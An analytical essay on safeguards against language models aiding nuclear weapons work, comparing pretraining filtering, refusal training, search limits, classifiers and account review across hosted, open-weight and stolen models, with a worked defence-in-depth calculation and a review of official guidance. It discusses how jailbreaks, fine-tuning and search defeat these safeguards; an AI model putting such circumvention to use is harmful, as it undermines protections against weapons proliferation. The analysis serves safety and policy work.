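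Khlaaf and West's paper includes a table of safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The highest of the four levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the lowest allows failure in 1% to 10% of them. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts in testing, which would put it in the lowest level, though Khlaaf and West don't apply the table to it. The comparison is rough because the levels describe whole systems in a defined setting, and the classifier is only one of several safeguards.

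Anthropic has argued publicly that the physics behind reactors can also be used to develop weapons, and that it should watch closely for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. It gives error rates for the classifier but no measurement of how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon, and it doesn't claim that Claude has helped anyone do so. It also says that a private company can't easily evaluate nuclear risks alone, which is why it went to the NNSA.

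The NNSA's involvement partly addresses the complaint that companies judge themselves, but it makes the secrecy worse. Axios also reported that the partnership had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, so the agency may be a prospective user of the model it was testing. That is unlikely to reassure Khlaaf and West, who consider the use of commercial models in national security a danger in itself.

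Khlaaf is right that the public evidence doesn't show that language models pose a nuclear threat. It doesn't rule one out either, because the most relevant tests are secret. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much a safeguard burdens users. Weak evidence may justify a monitor that interrupts nobody, although even that affects users' privacy. It is a poor reason to remove large parts of reactor physics from a model that engineers and students use.

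### Published and classified nuclear tests

Anthropic's recent reports contain much more about biology than about nuclear weapons. The company's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests and has sections on cybersecurity and automated research, but none on nuclear weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the next report, from November, and goes straight from biological threats to autonomy and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz was concentrating on what was new, so the report may still mention nuclear weapons.

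The September report also shows what a nuclear assessment could look like. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher threshold of functionally replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Allison and Herzog ask a very similar question about nuclear programmes, but the report doesn't answer it for nuclear weapons.

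Anthropic may have assessed nuclear risks under its separate compliance framework, but it doesn't publish the results it gets from the NNSA. OpenAI's published nuclear tests of deep research used no classified information. The published tests were therefore run by people who may not know which answers matter, and the results from people who do know are kept secret.

The NNSA could run a trial with cleared staff, comparing people who have a model with people who have the web alone, and publish only the size of the difference and the number of participants. The prompts and marked answers probably have to stay classified, but the overall difference is much less revealing. A would-be proliferator might still use the published figure to choose a model, so the agency could delay publication until the developer had strengthened the safeguards.

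Outsiders could run a less realistic trial on harmless tasks, such as reconstructing the history of a civilian reactor from scattered reports in several languages. The Forum has proposed developing tests for nuclear security that need no sensitive or classified information. A trial on harmless tasks would show how much a search-enabled model adds to ordinary research with old technical documents, which is the part of the uplift that filtering pretraining data is most likely to affect. It would not show whether a model could help build a weapon.

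## Choosing safeguards for hosted and open-weight models

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone runs such trials. The choice depends mostly on who runs the model and who controls its search tool, because a safeguard that works well on a company's servers may disappear once somebody else has the weights.

### Four situations

Only some hosted models have a search tool. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to one, and a thief can do the same with weights copied from a developer's servers. The table shows which safeguards still apply in each case.

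| Safeguard | Hosted, with search | Hosted, no search | Open-weight, user's own search | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Yes, but search can restore facts | Yes | Yes, but search and fine-tuning can restore facts | Yes, but search and fine-tuning can restore facts |
| Refusal training | Yes, though jailbreaks exist | Yes, though jailbreaks exist | Until somebody removes it | Until somebody removes it |
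| Limits on the search tool | Yes | Nothing to limit | No | No |
| Classifiers on questions and answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the user keeps them | No |
| Review of accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Filtering is the only safeguard that stays in force in all four columns without the user's cooperation, but a search tool undermines it more directly than it undermines the others. Even without search, a user can paste in a report, which leaves only refusal training and the classifiers as safeguards.

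Stolen weights resemble released ones, except that the developer never prepared them for release. If a company relied on classifiers and left the weapons literature in its training data, the thief gets a model trained on that literature without the classifiers. How much this matters depends on the thief. Copying a leading model from a well-defended company probably takes a government's resources, and a government gains little from what a model retains of public documents. Filtering the training data is more useful against a thief who sells the weights or posts them online, because a small group could then get them.

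### The redundancy argument

Jerry Wei's doubts about filtering suggest a more general argument, which would make filtering pointless on a hosted model even if the filter were perfect:

1. A search-enabled model can fetch the facts that the filter removed.
2. To stop the model from passing them on, the developer needs refusal training or monitoring.
3. Refusal training or monitoring that works on fetched facts also works on facts from the weights.
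4. So once the developer has either of these working, filtering adds nothing.

The first three steps are mostly sound, but the fourth holds only if "working" means that refusal or monitoring never fails. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed about one concerning prompt in 20 under favorable test conditions, and Rathi and Radford point out that people have found jailbreaks that take little effort, even for hosted models with classifiers. Filtering can prevent harm in cases the other safeguards miss.

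The argument also depends on the weights staying on the developer's servers. If someone steals them, or the developer later releases them, the developer can't monitor how those copies are used. At that point, it can't filter the training data without training a new model.

Filtering a hosted model is also easier to test than a classifier, according to O'Brien and colleagues. A developer can try to bring out dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning its own model in many different ways. If every attempt fails, that is strong evidence that the knowledge isn't in the weights, whereas a classifier that has stopped every known jailbreak may still fail against the next one. The fine-tuning tests cover only knowledge in the weights, so a developer would need a separate argument about what the model can do with a search tool.

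Filtering the training data can't be the main safeguard on a hosted model with search, because the model can still find the removed literature on the open web. A developer that has the resources for only a filter or a monitor should build the monitor.

### Adding up the layers

Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping safeguards defence in depth. One layer can catch what another misses, and a short calculation shows how much this might help with a hosted model.

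Suppose someone asks for a dangerous fact. Let k be the chance that the fact is in the model's weights, r the chance that the search tool supplies it, and m the chance that the output classifier misses the answer. The model needs only one of the two routes, so

P(user gets the fact) = m × [1 − (1 − k)(1 − r)]

In the invented example below, filtering lowers k from 90% to 30%, limits on the search tool lower r from 80% to 40%, and the classifier misses 5% of answers.

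| Added to the output classifier | Model has the fact | User gets it, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 49 |
| Filtering | 86% | 43 |
| Search limits | 94% | 47 |
| Both | 58% | 29 |

Filtering alone prevents 6 answers per 1,000 and search limits alone prevent 2, but together they prevent 20, because either measure does little while the model can still get the information the other way. A developer that filters its training data and then gives the model an unrestricted search tool loses much of the filter's benefit. If the model had no search tool, r would be zero, and filtering would cut the number of answers from 45 to 15.

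The redundancy argument would be right if m were zero, because the formula would then give zero for every figure in the last column, with or without the filter. But a reliable jailbreak effectively raises m to 1, and against someone who has one, the filter prevents 120 answers per 1,000 instead of 6.

These estimates assume that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful. A developer might train its filter and its output classifier on the same English examples, and both might then miss the same subjects. For the hosted model without search, 15 answers per 1,000 get through if the failures are independent. If the classifier's misses all concern facts that the filter also missed, 50 get through, as many as with no filter.

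A jailbreak that works through clever wording is unrelated to which documents the training-data filter missed, but a blind spot about a particular technical subject could easily affect both the filter and the safeguards against jailbreaks. Developers can reduce this overlap by having different people label the examples for each layer, although few people with enough knowledge of nuclear weapons are available.

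### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because filtering, the safeguard that survives release, only removes the fact from the training data, and the user controls whether the model can search the web. With no output classifier, m is 1. In the same invented example, a user with ordinary search gets the fact 980 times in 1,000 from an unfiltered model and 860 times from a filtered one. Filtering therefore prevents far more answers than it does on a hosted model with a working classifier, but the user still gets the fact most of the time.

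Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but warn that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information found through search, so they recommend several layers of safeguards. Releasing a model's weights removes most of the other layers. A developer can publish a guard model, which is a separate classifier for questions and answers. Tse and colleagues think this would help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, but more sophisticated users can switch it off.

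Tse and colleagues also explain why a safeguard that most people can't remove may still protect very little. They divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who never alter the weights to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users lack the computing power and skill to fine-tune the largest models, but a professional team could do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. With a nuclear filter, only that first team has to collect good training text. The resistance to fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* therefore measures how hard undoing the filter is for the most capable person willing to share the result.

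The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is fairly small. O'Brien and colleagues estimated it at six to twelve months in 2025. It may have narrowed since, because Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best open-weight models are increasingly at the frontier. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the gap in nuclear knowledge.

Even if open-weight models still trail hosted ones by a year, a classifier on a hosted model does little to delay a patient user. A weapons project takes years, so someone refused by a hosted model could wait for a downloadable model of similar ability. Monitoring still has some value, since not everyone will wait and a suspicious account may be worth investigating. But hosted safeguards mainly restrict access to whatever abilities the leading models have that downloadable models don't yet match.

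Filtering a single open-weight model has a similar weakness. If an equally capable unfiltered model is available, a would-be weapon designer will download that one instead. Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. By the same reasoning, filtering such a model removes minimal risk. Nobody can recall the unfiltered models already in circulation, but they will become outdated, so filtering could become more valuable if most leading developers of open-weight models adopted it. That would require cooperation between competitors in several countries, some of which are reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with each other.

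A developer could also delay the release or keep the weights private. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still act, but doesn't restore any control after the weights are published. Keeping the weights private would avoid that loss of control, but users couldn't run the model on their own computers with sensitive data, and outside researchers would find it harder to check the developer's claims.

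Nuclear weapons get little attention in this framework too. Its "red lines", outcomes that should stop a release, cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, mass manipulation and loss of control. A developer could follow them closely without testing what information its model can give about nuclear weapons.

### Cost and speed of change

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, compare safeguards by the resources they need and how easily a developer can change them. They rate pretraining filtering as needing very high computing resources and considerable expertise, and as having fundamental effects on the model. Controls applied while the model is answering need far less of both and are easy to change, but have only superficial effects.

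Filtering takes far less compute than training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training text in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different data, but it shows that if a filter misses a group of documents or removes too much reactor physics, most of the compute needed to fix the mistake goes to retraining the model.

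A developer can add a site to a blocklist almost immediately and can often adjust a classifier within days. These controls cost money for as long as the model is in use, because a classifier reads every conversation, whereas filtering the training data adds no cost per question. For a hosted model, being able to correct errors quickly is probably worth the running cost. After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can't impose these controls on people who run their own copies.

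It seems reasonable to filter a narrow set of documents and use classifiers for the rest. A detailed technical report on weapon design from the 1950s is unlikely to become harmless, so permanently filtering it out is fairly safe. Anthropic found that whether a question about enrichment is suspicious can depend on the week's news, so developers need to be able to revise that judgement, which they can do with a classifier.

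### Versions for the public and for vetted users

A developer can avoid part of the trade-off between safety and usefulness by making two versions of a model. In reply to Wei's account, Kyle O'Brien suggested training one model on filtered text, copying it, and training the copy further on the removed documents. The general public would use the filtered model, which O'Brien thought would suit more than 99% of users. Specialists would register in advance to use the copy.

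GRAM, with its removable nuclear module, could produce both versions from a single training run. Maiwald and colleagues see the ability to produce two such models as an advantage of one alternative over filtering. The approach could especially suit open-weight developers, because they could publish the version without the module and host the complete one behind classifiers. Tse and colleagues mention withholding modules at release in this way, but note that researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

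Search makes a second, specialist version of the model less necessary. If a search tool can supply the missing facts to a would-be weapon designer, it can also supply them to a reactor engineer. The specialist version would mainly help with work that depends on judging many documents together, which a filtered model may do badly. Most nuclear engineers and historians would probably gain more from a classifier that interrupted them less often, and a vetted account can provide that without a second model. A restricted document store is another cheaper option, since the developer can add or remove documents without retraining the model.

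The specialist version is also a more attractive target for theft. Filtering the public version would not limit someone who had copied the specialist one. A developer with two versions therefore has to protect the specialist version at least as carefully as it would have protected a single unfiltered model.

### What official guidance asks for

European and American guidance treats filtering as one option among several. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

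The chapter's examples of optional safeguards include filtering training data, checking inputs and outputs, refusal training, limiting access to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first. Its example of data to filter is text that might teach a model bad habits, such as giving misleading accounts of its reasoning, rather than text containing dangerous facts.

Companies must update their risk report if a change seriously undermines their case that the model is safe, and the provision lists access to additional tools as an example. A company that relied on a filter would therefore have good reason to reassess the model before giving it a search tool.

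The second provision requires companies to protect weights from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. If open models are still six to twelve months behind, a leading hosted model could qualify for the exemption within about a year of its release. The exemption makes sense if a thief could download something better, but less so if the downloadable model's training data was filtered and the hosted model's wasn't, because the hosted model might then contain more information about nuclear weapons despite being less capable overall.

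The main US document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still a draft. Its voluntary guidelines ask developers to identify possible misuse, protect the model from unauthorised access where necessary, measure and reduce the risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish how they did all this. The guidelines cover only the risk that a model adds to existing dangers.

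NIST names nuclear weapons among the possible misuses, but its detailed appendices on particular risks cover only chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also warns that safeguards are often brittle and that controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model does. The point about materials applies to nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get. According to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, the agency's first draft gave filtering training data, limiting access and improving protection against theft as examples of safeguards.

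The draft's future is uncertain. NIST stopped taking comments in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows that the agency is still processing them and has not issued a final version. NIST wrote the draft partly to carry out the previous administration's executive order on AI, and Ball and Hackemann note that the current administration has repealed existing AI regulation.

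Chinese guidance matters too, because Chinese companies such as Z.AI release open-weight models that people can download anywhere. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. A prohibition may influence a company that builds a product on the model, but is unlikely to deter someone who runs the model in private and wants a bomb.

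### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann object that the methods developers use to remove dangerous knowledge can also remove politically inconvenient knowledge. They cite press reports that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information from training data and keep lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly also requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

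The effects of filtering can spread beyond the companies that do it, so a developer can end up with a censored model without intending to. Ball and Hackemann say that even Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so heavily shaped the text available for training.

Search weakens a censor's training-data filter just as it weakens a nuclear one. A model that learned nothing about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in training could still read about it on the open web. A government that also controls search results can close both routes, and as in the calculation above, the two controls together are much more effective than either alone. This is uncomfortable for developers, because filtering both training data and search results is the best protection against nuclear misuse but is also what a censor would want.

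Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments already have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, and because courts in democracies can protect free speech. They accept the point about governments but note that protection by the courts depends on a country having suitable laws and the will to enforce them. They ask for independent audits, competition between developers and more openness about how companies train their models, but not for an end to safety research.

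A nuclear filter probably gives censors little new, since word lists and text classifiers are already widely available. The greater danger is that a filter's scope could expand unnoticed. If a company can't publish its list of removed documents because of security concerns, it could give in to pressure to remove criticism of a weapons programme too, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Auditors with security clearances could check the list for such criticism and publish only the number of documents they found.
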